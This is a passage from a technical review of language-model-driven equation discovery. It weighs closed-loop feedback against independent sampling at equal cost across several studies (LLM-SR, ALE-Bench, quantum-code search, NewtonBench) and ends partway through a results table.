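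| Outcome | Formulas all models recalled (11) | Formulas no model recalled (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Real: beat the published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Real: about equal to it | 49% | 16% |
| Parallel: found at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
| Parallel: found the full altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

In the parallel setting, knowing the published formula helped models find that formula but did not help them find the full altered law. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen models found the published formula, and none found the full altered law.

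Every full success includes the published form, so the last two rows can be combined. Once models had the published form, they found the rest of the law about 14% of the time for familiar formulas and about 20% for unfamiliar ones. Models may anchor on a familiar equation and stop searching once it fits fairly well. Changes to famous laws may also be harder to detect, since the simulator's noise can have up to a ninth of the variance of the law itself. With only 11 familiar formulas, the difference could also be chance.

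Similarly, in the real setting, models often only matched the published formula when they knew it, and beat it more often when they did not. Recall may discourage further search, but famous formulas may also leave less room for improvement. A better fit also does not show that a model has found the mechanism. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula for the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, but recovered only the general trend in the parallel version of that problem.

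Differences between models give clearer evidence that inference from data is separate from recall. GPT-6 recalled no more formulas than GPT-5.5 (33.9% and 34.7%), but its average structure score in the parallel setting was 72, while GPT-5.5's was 58. Huang and colleagues put the 95% interval for this difference at 9 to 20 points. GPT-6 found the full altered law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formula no model had recalled. GPT-4o-mini never found the full law. The exact percentages depend on answers being graded by another language model, which gave the same level as the experts in two thirds of a sample and was almost always within one level.

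A data-blind proposer could not have told the two worlds apart, because the altered problems keep the scientific context of the originals. It would draw its proposals from the same distribution in both, so only measurements could show which law applies. But it might still have proposed the altered law. Huang and colleagues obtained their hidden laws by asking AI agents for plausible variants of a published formula, then screening the variants against data and scientific constraints. GPT-4o also generated the invented terms in LLM-SRBench. Language models can therefore write such forms when asked for unusual ones, whereas in the recall test they were asked for the most commonly cited formula. Asking for variants would let a data-blind proposer reach more laws, but it would also spread the probability over many more candidates, so finding the right one would take more samples.

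## Whether feedback beats more samples at equal cost

Drawing more samples costs money, but so does feedback, because the language model has to process every earlier candidate and test result in its prompt. The practical question is which method finds more for the same money.

In a fair comparison, both methods use the same language model, and their prompts contain the same scientific knowledge. The same evaluator fits the constants and picks the best hypothesis using the same data. Otherwise the closed loop may win only because it could use measurements to choose among hypotheses, as can happen in comparisons with data-blind proposal.

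The budgets must also match, and the result of the comparison can depend on how they are measured. Counting calls treats a prompt of 200 words as equal to one of 20,000. Counting tokens corrects this, but providers usually charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. Measuring the budget in money accounts for that difference, though prices change. When testing is slow, as with a large simulation, the number of candidates tested may matter most.

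If a revised candidate costs c times as much as a fresh one, the budget for N fresh candidates buys N/c revised ones. When success is rare, feedback is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the average chance of success per candidate by more than a factor of c.

### LLM-SR without its loop

Shojaee and colleagues removed parts of LLM-SR one at a time on an oscillator problem, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. Removing iterative refinement raised the out-of-domain NMSE from 0.0000381 to 0.181, an almost 5,000-fold increase.

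The two versions may not have drawn the same number of samples. A normal run writes about 10,000 skeletons. Shojaee and colleagues describe the other version as sampling from the model without the optimisation loop, but they don't give a sample count in their account of the ablation. The sample count could decide the result. If each skeleton has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, 10,000 independent draws will include a right one 63% of the time, compared with 0.04% for a single batch of four.

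Even with equal samples, one problem would be weak evidence, because the error depends heavily on the language model. On the same problem, the full system's out-of-domain error was more than 20,000 times higher with Mixtral (0.029) than with GPT-4o (0.0000013). GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than current models. A model that more often writes the right form needs fewer samples to find it, so feedback can save fewer samples.

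This law also suits a loop. With x for position, v for velocity and t for time, it is:

acceleration = 0.3 sin t − 0.5v³ − xv − 5x·e^(x/2)

Because the law is a sum, the score can improve as the search finds each term. LLM-SR found the sine early and more complicated terms later, as expected from the two-term argument. Its final equation has the first three terms right but 5(1 − eˣ) in place of the fourth. This expression stays close to the correct term over the range of the data (at x = 1, it is −8.6 and the correct term is −8.2), so the loop reached this small an error without finding the exact law. A program could also have combined terms from independent proposals, but this ablation did not test that.

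### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared program-search methods at equal cost on nine problems on mathematical bounds, including circle packing, that had been used to test AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, a Gemini 2.5 model and a similar prompt with little specialist knowledge.

One study compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and a simple sequential method. The sequential method generates 20 programs per round. After the first round, each prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, along with the bounds they achieved. The method starts over after ten rounds, keeping no earlier programs. It is a closed loop because the prompts include these bounds, even though it doesn't select programs by how good their bounds are.

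Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The published bounds also allow a direct comparison of the two simple methods:

| Comparison | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling against ShinkaEvolve | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential method against ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sequential method against independent sampling | 4 | 3 | 2 |

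These results give more reason to doubt elaborate evolutionary methods than to doubt feedback, since the simple loop did slightly better than independent sampling. But Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Some of the margins were also tiny. On one problem, where lower is better, independent sampling reached 0.3811 and ShinkaEvolve 0.3810.

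Reformulating one of the problems improved results more than changing the search method did. On the "uncertainty inequality", all three methods reached 0.3521, the same as AlphaEvolve, which had improved on an earlier bound of 0.3523. The programs searched for the coefficients of a function built from a few standard polynomials. After Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed four more, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In equation discovery, the corresponding choices are which variables to measure and which operators to permit. Neither feedback nor extra samples will help if the true law contains a sine but the permitted operators don't include it.

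Feedback mattered more in a separate test on ten machine-learning competitions. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to allow rounds of debugging even for the independent samples. With 24 hours per competition, the sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling did so on three.

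### Counting every token

The most detailed comparison of costs is *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026). It gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 40 programming-contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. These problems have no known exact solution. One, for example, is to plan a patrol route for a camera car. A search receives its programs' results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determine the final score.

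The researchers counted every token that the model read or wrote, including its reasoning. They define the token price of a program as:

token price = tokens spent / programs tested

For best-of-N, this is 600,000/96 = 6,250 tokens. The table gives the same calculation for three methods that use feedback:

| Method | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 6,250 | 1,426 |
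| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 16,700 | 1,458 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement writes a program, revises it using the test results for up to six turns in all, and then starts again from the problem statement. Sequential refinement keeps revising in one long chain. The port is the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive of programs and puts some of them in each prompt. (Xu and colleagues give a higher price for the port, 25,900 tokens, possibly because they averaged the prices of individual problems.)

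Independent refinement scored 133 points higher than best-of-N and beat it on 28 of the 40 problems. The feedback more than made up for each program costing 1.8 times as much. The port scored 24 points lower than best-of-N, and its programs cost 3.6 times as much. With three runs per method, the experiment can reliably detect differences of about 61 points, so it shows no clear difference between the port and best-of-N.

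The port used more tokens per program than FlashEvolve, a refinement method that Xu and colleagues designed, and gained less from each program. In an earlier set of runs, the port tested 47 programs with 1.2 million tokens. FlashEvolve tested 39 with half as many tokens and still scored 108 points higher. Programs from the archive filled almost half of the port's typical prompt, and one in five of its calls produced nothing to test.

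Setting equal budgets in tokens rather than dollars favoured best-of-N, which uses a larger share of its tokens for output, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. On a subset of ten problems, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 for best-of-N, $4.40 for FlashEvolve and $3.56 for an earlier configuration of the port. At equal cost, refinement's lead over best-of-N would probably have been larger, and the port might also have moved slightly ahead of best-of-N.

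The advantage of refinement was less clear elsewhere. On 36 other optimisation problems, independent refinement scored 87.4% of a reference value and best-of-N scored 84.8%, a gap barely detectable with three runs. On ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff, best-of-N led by 75.2% to 73.2%, a difference well within the noise. On the 40 ALE-Bench problems, independent refinement led by 78 points with GPT-5.2 but by only 25 with Gemini 3 Flash.

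Xu and colleagues also tested which features of refinement mattered. Starting new attempts from the best program so far, instead of from scratch, added 41 points over five runs, a gain that could be due to chance. Neither rules for stopping unpromising attempts nor notes carried from one attempt to the next made a clear difference. A plain loop with regular fresh starts was enough to get the measurable benefit.

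Another experiment shortened the feedback, which normally included error messages and the status, score and run time of individual test cases. With full feedback, independent refinement fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs on the next turn. This fell to 41% without the error messages, and to 36% with only the total score and the number of valid cases. Detailed feedback clearly helped the model repair programs, but its effect on the best program found within 600,000 tokens was uncertain, because shortening the feedback lowered the final scores by only 13 to 42 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

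### When independent samples are all alike

In *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families*, Baek, Won and Kim (2026) found that the value of feedback can depend on the advice in the prompt. In their October 2026 experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs that search for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect quantum information from noise.

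Under the independent method, the model revised the same starting program seven times, seeing that program's results but never those of its own revisions. Under the loop, it wrote seven programs one after another, seeing the best and latest ones with their scores. Both methods used the same rule to choose a winner. Baek and colleagues ran this comparison ten times under each of four conditions: no advice, advice on how to represent a code, advice on what objective to minimise, and advice on how to alter candidates and when to restart.

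They then tested each winning program on new random seeds. A program that found the target code after h of at most B evaluations scored 1 − h/B, so finding it after 2,500 of 10,000 evaluations scored 0.75. A program that failed scored 0.

Feedback clearly helped in only one condition, when the advice was about altering candidates and restarting. It raised the average score in that condition from 0.146 to 0.349, with a gain in all ten runs. The programs' success rate also rose on longer codes that had not been used to write or choose them, from 13.4% to 62.5% at length 13 and from 0.9% to 33.4% at length 15.

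With no advice, or with advice on representation, the loop scored slightly lower than independent sampling, but the differences could be due to chance. With advice on the objective, both methods failed almost every time. Feedback gives the model little useful information if every candidate scores close to zero.

In the condition where feedback helped, 69 of the 70 independently written programs behaved identically during training, so seven samples were little more useful than one. The loop cost 1.31 times as much as independent sampling, and Baek and colleagues did not compare the two at equal cost. The extra spending probably doesn't explain the gain, though, because it would have bought only about two more independent programs per run, nearly all of them the same. A prompt that asks for varied programs might have been a cheaper remedy.

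Two earlier experiments, with broader advice and eight runs each, found no clear benefit from the loop. It led by 0.099 and 0.079, but eight runs could reliably detect only differences above about 0.3. Baek and colleagues also raised the number of independent programs from seven to twelve, which roughly matched the loop's input tokens and exceeded its output tokens by 44%. The average score was 0.369 with seven programs and 0.342 with twelve. Extra candidates can lower the final score because the winner is chosen using a small number of trial runs, so a lucky program can displace a better one.

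### How loops waste their budget

Anchoring can be just as damaging as the long prompts in the ShinkaEvolve port. On one contest problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, the first program it kept had failed every public test. Later programs that also failed every test only tied with it, so it remained the "best" program and the starting point for new attempts. The stopping rule ended each of those attempts after two turns.

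Best-of-N also scored zero in every run of two batches, so more sampling was not a reliable solution. Sequential refinement did better by continuing to revise, and in one batch 46% of its programs for this problem passed at least some tests. Feedback was useful here, but FlashEvolve's rule for choosing what to revise kept the model from benefiting from it.

Selection also reduces variety. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, explain this with a simplified evolutionary search that only selects and never adds new candidates. In each round, a candidate with error h survives with probability proportional to e^(−βh), where a larger β means stricter selection. After n rounds:

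share of the population ∝ e^(−nβh)

For the falling object, the power law has an NMSE of 0.0005 and kv² has an NMSE of 0.02. If they start in equal numbers and β is 10, the power law outnumbers kv² by 7 to 1 after ten rounds and by about 350 to 1 after thirty. By then the search has almost lost kv², which needed only one more term.

Their system, EvoDiverse, maintains a "cold" population with strict selection and a "hot" one with tolerant selection. From time to time it proposes swapping a cold candidate for a hot one, and accepts with probability:

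min(1, exp[−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h₂ − h₁)])

Here h₁ and β₁ belong to the cold population, h₂ and β₂ to the hot population, and β₁ is larger than β₂. The program adjusts ξ to keep the swap rate roughly constant. A hot candidate with a lower error always moves to the cold population, and one with a higher error sometimes does. A form such as kv² can therefore remain in the hot population while the search refines the current leading form in the cold one.

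Wang and colleagues report that their method finds better and more varied candidates than standard evolutionary search does with the same number of tests, including on equations from LLM-SRBench. Both methods are closed loops, so the comparison does not show how either would perform against independent sampling.

Loops can also repeat earlier work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, with 100 iterations per run. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were identical to lines deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the runs. Half of these lines returned within about five iterations, though restoring a deleted line is sometimes right.

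The final program was typically only four to six revisions away from the starting one, so most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

Much of the later progress on the mathematical problems may have been numerical tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted their constants with a conventional optimiser, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. Their analysis has no independent-sampling baseline, so it shows that loops waste effort but not that sampling would do better.

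### From programs to equations

These experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. At equal cost, archive-based evolution had no consistent advantage over independent sampling on the mathematical problems or in the contests. Short loops with regular fresh starts did clearly better on ALE-Bench and slightly better on the mathematical problems. The quantum-code experiment shows that feedback can help a great deal when independent samples are nearly identical, provided that the scores distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

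LLM-SR also uses an archive, but prompt length should matter less in equation discovery because an equation skeleton is usually a few lines long, while a contest program can be much longer. LLM-SR shows the model two earlier skeletons and gets four new ones from each prompt, so the factor c should be much closer to 1 than the port's 3.6. Feedback would then be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only a little.

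Program search differs from equation discovery in other ways that favor feedback. A language model that writes programs often has to tune their constants, and tuning was the most common kind of edit in Pelleriti and colleagues' data. In equation discovery, the evaluator fits the constants in both open and closed loops. Contest programs also fail in ways that error messages help to repair, and a short formula has fewer ways to fail like this.

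The aims also differ. The goal in a contest is a higher score, but a loop that settles on the power law for drag has improved its score without finding the correct law. A lead of 133 contest points therefore can't be converted into an expected gain in symbolic accuracy.

Program search experiments show what feedback costs and how loops fail more clearly than they show how many more laws feedback would find. By the two-term argument, a loop should still do better on laws with several terms that the model seldom writes, but none of these experiments tests that case at equal cost. A small batch of independent proposals can help researchers decide how to spend the rest of a budget. If nearly all the skeletons are the same and none fits, more draws from the same prompt are unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on a different prompt or on feedback.

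## What feedback must contain, and whether models use it

A closed loop may outperform an open one because of its evaluator, or because the language model writes better candidates after reading the results. Yuh and colleagues tested each explanation separately in their experiment loop, Bayesian Model Discovery, with Claude Opus 5.5 proposing the candidates.

### Evaluation without feedback

Their first test used 217 runs, each with 20 measurements taken under random conditions. Claude received the first ten measurements and proposed 11 forms. The researchers added the true form, so every pool of 12 contained the right answer. Four methods then predicted new results from the same pool and the same 20 measurements. The table gives their errors relative to the first method.

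| Method | Enzymes | Ecology and statistics | Forces | Altered physical laws | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude predicts directly, with no equation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude picks a form and its constants | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Claude picks the form, software fits the constants | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Software fits every form and picks by evidence | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

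The overall error falls by a factor of 4.7 from top to bottom. None of the four methods returned a test result to Claude, so an open-loop system with a good evaluator could achieve all of this gain.

The improvement varied by task. On the ecology and statistics tasks, fitting the constants made the predictions worse, perhaps because Claude had picked the true form in only 5 of 27 runs and fitting can't correct a wrong form. Picking by evidence found the true form in 17 of those runs. It also found the true form in 25 of 30 force runs, compared with 15 for Claude. On the altered physical laws, however, Claude picked the true form in 63 of 70 runs, and picking by evidence found it in only 55. Evidence depends on the assumed prior for the constants as well as on the fit, so a correct form with unusual constants can score lower than a wrong one.

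Across all 217 runs, picking by evidence raised the share of correct choices from 79% to 85%. But enzyme and altered-law tasks make up 160 of those runs, and when the four benchmarks are weighted equally, the share rises from 64% to 80%.

### What the model gains from seeing the results

The other test kept the fitting, the weighting and the choice of experiments, and changed only what Claude could read. Yuh and colleagues call one kind of feedback beliefs, which are each form's evidence, probability and estimated constants. The other kind, diagnostics, is the residuals of every form in the pool. Claude received both kinds, only beliefs, only diagnostics, or neither. All four versions started from the same measurements, candidates and fits, on nine enzyme tasks and five force tasks with three runs each.

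On both benchmarks, the final error was lowest with both kinds of feedback and highest with neither. Either kind alone generally helped, but the more helpful kind differed between the benchmarks. Yuh and colleagues published these results as curves, without error figures or confidence intervals for the differences, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The version with neither kind of feedback was not fully open loop. Claude could still read the measurements and the list of candidates in the pool. The software had filled that pool with the forms that had the most evidence, so a form's survival was a clue to how well it fitted. This probably makes feedback look less valuable than it would in a comparison with a proposer that knew nothing about the results. However, once the four versions had different candidates, they chose different experiments, so part of the gain may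 come from better measurements rather than from better proposals made with the same data.

Residuals can also be misleading. The software divides each one by the spread of results that the candidate predicts, so a candidate with the wrong form can still have small residuals if its assumed measurement noise is large. A miss of 4 units gives a residual of 4 if the assumed noise is 1 unit, but only 1 if the assumed noise is 4 units. The prompt given to Claude includes a warning about this.

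### Scoring each term

A single error score also doesn't show which terms to keep when an equation with several terms scores badly. For an equation with six terms, finding out from scores alone would take six more tests, each with one term left out.

IGSR, the system that Saveliev and colleagues tried on the simulated lung tumour, makes this calculation for every term. Its equations are weighted sums of terms, and the influence of term j is:

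Δⱼ = (mean squared error without term j) − (mean squared error of the full equation)

Both errors come from validation data, which the software holds back from fitting. The other terms keep the weights they had in the full equation.

Suppose a model proposes v, v² and log v for the falling object. Least squares gives them weights of 2, 1 and 0, and the full equation fits exactly. Using the same five speeds for validation to keep the example short, the influences are:

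Δ for v = (2² + 4² + 6² + 8² + 10²)/5 = 44

Δ for v² = (1² + 4² + 9² + 16² + 25²)/5 = 195.8

Δ for log v = 0

The term to drop is log v. Because IGSR leaves the other weights alone, it needs only one fit to score all the terms, but the figure of 44 overstates how much the equation depends on v. If the software removed v and then refitted v², the error would be only 2.6, because v² can largely replace v.

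In each round, the language model proposes about five terms, the software fits them together with the existing ones, and a sorting rule keeps the six most influential. A tree search selects which equation to extend next, so the system can return to an earlier equation if extending a later one doesn't help. By default, the model receives the surviving terms and the change in overall error, but only the sorting rule uses the influence scores.

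Saveliev and colleagues also tried versions in which a second language model picks the terms, with or without the influence scores. The table gives the average NMSE over 25 runs on a tumour treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

| What picks the terms | With tree search | Without tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting rule, using influence scores | 0.0008 | 0.63 |
| Language model, shown influence scores | 0.0013 | 0.30 |
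| Language model, shown only the overall error | 0.29 | 4.85 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the feedback's content, because a language model picks in both. Influence scores cut the error about 230-fold with the tree search and 16-fold without it. The 230-fold figure is less certain because the average of 0.29 has a 95% interval of ±0.64, which suggests that a few very bad runs produced most of that average. Without the tree search, the intervals don't overlap.

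The ablation shows that a language model can use term-by-term scores when they are in its prompt. But the task was easy, since the instructions told the model to drop terms with scores near zero, and a sorting rule did about as well. The ablation doesn't show whether the scores would help a model propose better terms.

Influence scores also apply only to terms the model has already proposed. In this simulation, the tumour's growth includes the term x log x, where x is its volume. Twelve of the 25 runs found that term. The other 13 approximated it with √x and log x, which had enough influence to stay in the equation, and their scores did not indicate that a different term belonged there.

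### Analysing the data before proposing

When a law multiplies its variables together, even a correct factor may not improve the score, as the xz example showed. If the quantities are positive, taking logarithms can avoid this problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For example, Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance R from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit it. Dividing log 11.86 by log 5.2 gives 1.5, the exponent in T ∝ R^1.5.

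ProAug, the system in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression*, has its model write code for such calculations before each proposal. A case study shows what they can add. The law was a product and quotient of four inputs, without names or any physical description, and DeepSeek-V3.1 searched for it through 100 rounds of LLM-SR. With no data in the prompt, or with 12 raw data points, the error fell slowly. A third version of the prompt added summary statistics, including how closely the logarithm of the output followed the logarithm of each input. From these the model inferred the form

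y = x₀ᵃ x₁ᵇ x₂ᶜ x₃ᵈ

and left the exponents to the optimiser. The NMSE fell to about 10⁻¹³. The researchers had chosen these statistics by hand, and they suit a product of powers especially well.

In the full system, the model decides what to calculate. The main test covered 17 rearranged Feynman equations and 16 partly invented problems from LLM-SRBench, with 150 rounds and three runs per problem. The table gives the average normalized mean squared error (NMSE).

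| Model | Rearranged: LLM-SR | Rearranged: ProAug | Partly invented: LLM-SR | Partly invented: ProAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.258 | 0.145 | 0.480 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.230 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.036 |

ProAug had the lower average error in every comparison, but not in every field. With DeepSeek-V3.1, its error on the biology problems was 0.094, compared with 0.060 for LLM-SR. On chemistry with Qwen3-4B, its error was 0.005, compared with less than 0.00001 for LLM-SR. Each field had only three to five problems, so one failure can determine its average. Both methods ran for the same number of rounds, but ProAug used more computation because it makes an extra model call to write the analysis code.

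Adding information did not always help. When every prompt to DeepSeek-V3.1 contained the same hand-picked statistics, the average error on the partly invented problems rose from 0.071 to 0.288. A correlation with log x is useful if the law is a product of powers, but may distract the model otherwise.

An open-loop proposer could receive such statistics too, because no candidate has to be tested to produce them.

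### Turning residuals into a suggestion

*Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines a data summary of this kind with two checks on the candidate equation. One looks for patterns in its residuals, and the other checks its physical units, which rules out adding a length to a time. Fitted constants can have units of their own, so the unit check is weaker for equations with many free constants. The model receives this report, a written summary of what has worked so far, and an instruction to refine the equation, change it more boldly, combine it with another or start again.

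One of their examples starts from an equation with the terms xt and x³ and a mean squared error of 0.44. The true law also contains sin t. Given a report that the residuals had a correlation of −0.67 with sin t and that a periodic term might be missing, the model added sin t, and the error fell to about 10⁻¹¹. Without the report, the model added x² to the same starting equation, and the error fell to 0.12. A search guided only by the score would have registered this as an improvement and might have kept the wrong term.

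A tool like this can suggest only the patterns it checks for. In a chemistry example, the residuals curved like a parabola when plotted against a concentration A, and the model correctly added A². The revised equation still lacked the law's third term, cos(log A), a less obvious pattern to test for.

Pang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the 44 physics problems of LLM-SRBench, with Qwen3-4B as the proposer. Removing the three diagnostic tools hurt performance most, raising the average NMSE from 0.0004 to 0.025 and reducing the number of problems solved to within 1% from seven to two. Removing the written summary raised the NMSE to 0.0013, and always telling the model to refine raised it to 0.0087. Because the researchers removed the three tools together, the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the residuals and how much from the data summary.

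Their main results also include a comparison that the original LLM-SR ablation did not settle. They ran best-of-N and LLM-SR on the whole benchmark with 1,000 candidates each, and gave their own system at most 400. The table shows how many problems each method solved to within 1%, excluding the worst 5% of predictions.

| Method | Rearranged (111), Llama-3.1-8B | Rearranged (111), Qwen3-4B | Partly invented (129), Llama-3.1-8B | Partly invented (129), Qwen3-4B |
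|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 38 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| LLM-SR | 38 | 29 | 27 | 22 |
| Deliberate Evolution | 40 | 56 | 29 | 29 |

LLM-SR's loop barely improved on best-of-N for the rearranged textbook equations, but for the partly invented ones it solved 19 more problems with Llama and three more with Qwen. The two-term argument predicts roughly this for laws that the model seldom writes. However, the comparison is at equal numbers of candidates, and LLM-SR's longer prompts use more tokens.

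The richer guidance in Deliberate Evolution nearly doubled LLM-SR's total of solved problems on the rearranged equations with Qwen, but added only two with Llama. The same kind of feedback can therefore help one model much more than another of similar size.

### A test with shuffled outcomes

These ablations all remove information from the prompt. A stricter control keeps the feedback but makes it false. If the system then does just as well, the model can't have been using the content of the feedback.

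Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran this control in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, but on a laboratory task, so their results bear only indirectly on equation discovery. The task was to find genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off, such as those that change its production of an immune signal. In each of five rounds, a language model picked 128 genes from more than 18,000 and received their results from experiments biologists had already done. The score was the number of "hits", genes with an effect above a threshold. In the control, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, including which ones counted as hits.

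The table adds up the average number of hits on five datasets.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |

Choosing genes at random gave 152 hits. Claude's lead over random choice remained after the shuffling, so it must have come from the model's prior knowledge of genes. Qwen had no such lead.

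The true results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues applied Linear UCB, a standard statistical method, to the language models' own numerical representations of the genes. It fits a linear formula to the results so far and favours genes whose predicted results are high or uncertain. It found 226 hits with Llama's representations and 270 with Qwen's, well above what the models found when given the same results in a prompt. Another classical method, based on Gaussian processes, was less convincing, finding far more hits than the models on one dataset but fewer than random choice on the other four.

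Gupta and colleagues then tested a hybrid in which the language model named five promising genes per round and a program filled the batch with untested genes similar to them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the better version of this hybrid found 454 hits. An agent in which the same model chose the whole batch, with a tool for looking up similar genes, found 293. The hybrid found only 240 when these five genes were random, so the model's knowledge helped even though its use of feedback was doubtful.

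These results are limited evidence against closed-loop equation discovery, for two reasons. The shuffling test used models from 2024, which are far weaker than Claude Opus 5.5. Its feedback was also harder to interpret than the feedback in equation discovery. A curve in the residuals points to a missing term, whereas a list of gene names and numbers helps only if the model can work out what the successful genes have in common. That could explain why Yuh and colleagues found a benefit from feedback and Gupta and colleagues did not.

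But the two studies also used different controls. Removing residuals from a prompt shortens it and changes its format, and either change could affect the proposals. Shuffling keeps the length and format and breaks only the link between each candidate and its results. A convincing test for equation discovery would give the proposer another candidate's residuals and check whether its next equations get worse.

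### Letting the model steer and the numbers decide

Designers can also limit the damage from misread feedback by giving the language model fewer decisions. In LLM-PySR, the model-steered version of PySR that Xie and colleagues favour, the language model sets the limits of PySR's search, comments on how much scientific sense the formulas make, and summarises the successes and failures for the next round. But whether a formula is judged a success depends on numerical thresholds alone. At the end, a program removes any part of the final formula that doesn't improve its accuracy.

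Here the model uses test results only to decide where PySR should search, so misreading them wastes a round of searching. If the model instead decides which formulas to keep, it can discard a correct one. Xie and colleagues saw signs of this when they let the model make that decision. Their system did surprisingly badly on an oscillator problem, which they attribute to the model's difficulty in distinguishing formulas whose residuals differ only slightly.

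The fixed-pool test partly supports this division of labour. Picking by evidence did much better than Claude on the ecology and force tasks, but Claude did better on the altered physical laws. Numerical rules therefore do not always choose better than a model, at least when the model is strong and there is little data.

Xie and colleagues also applied LLM-PySR to real data on lithium-ion batteries, to predict how many charging cycles a battery will last from its early behaviour. The system settled on a single variable, d, the largest drop in the discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100. PySR found the formula:

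log₁₀(lifetime) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|

The formula predicts a lifetime of about 1,290 cycles for d = 0.02 ampere-hours and about 330 for d = 0.1. On 40 batteries that the system had not used for fitting, it explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of lifetime, with a typical error of about 20% in lifetime. The absolute value puts a kink in the curve at d = 0.0411, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a boundary between mild and severe early wear. Battery researchers already knew that the discharge curve can shift long before a battery visibly loses capacity, so the language model may have recalled which variable to use, but the position of the kink had to come from the data.

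Numerical rules still can't make up for a variable or an operator that the model leaves out of the search.

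## Whether these systems can discover laws on their own

Equation-discovery systems can run for hours without help, but on a problem that people have set up. Similarly, a thermostat runs a closed loop unattended, but someone else decides what it controls and at what temperature. Discovering a law involves choosing the question, the variables, the experiments and the test of success, as well as writing an equation. A system is autonomous to the extent that it makes these choices itself.

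### What people supply

The table shows who makes each choice in three systems: the data-blind baseline of LLM-SRBench, LLM-SR, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* on its enzyme tasks.

| Choice | Data-blind baseline (open loop) | LLM-SR (closed loop) | LLM-AutoSciLab (experiment loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People |
| Variables | People | People | People list them, the system finds which matter |
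| Experiments | People | People | The system, within set ranges |
| Test of success | People | People | People |

Returning results to the model leaves all of these choices to people. LLM-SR also needs its designers to supply a starting program. An experiment loop, by contrast, takes over one choice and part of another. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern across AI for science, where systems generally assume that someone has already specified the task, the constraints and the evaluation criteria. These choices can matter a great deal. In the tests on mathematical bounds, the researchers improved one result more by reformulating the problem than by any change of search method.

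In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) distinguish small cycles of hypothesis and experiment from the larger cycle in which a scientific community decides what to ask. They consider the small cycles easier to automate because they are better defined. They suggest that people could run the larger cycle and leave the small ones to machines, but they want systems that eventually set their own goals.

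### Altered laws in NewtonBench

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) test the small cycle with altered versions of 12 physical laws, including those for gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay. They wrote each law as a tree and changed its operators or numbers, for example by turning a square into a cube. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make it medium, and another one or two make it hard. As with the parallel worlds of Huang and colleagues, a model that only recalls the textbook law will be wrong.

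Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which gives 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model chooses the law's inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the resulting force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. The model might receive only data on how objects move, and have to infer the force using other equations in the prompt.

The table gives the symbolic accuracy of five of the eleven models, averaged over four runs. The last column covers only the hard laws in the most complex setting.

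| Model | All tasks, no code tool | All tasks, with code tool | Hardest tasks, no code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | 16.7% |
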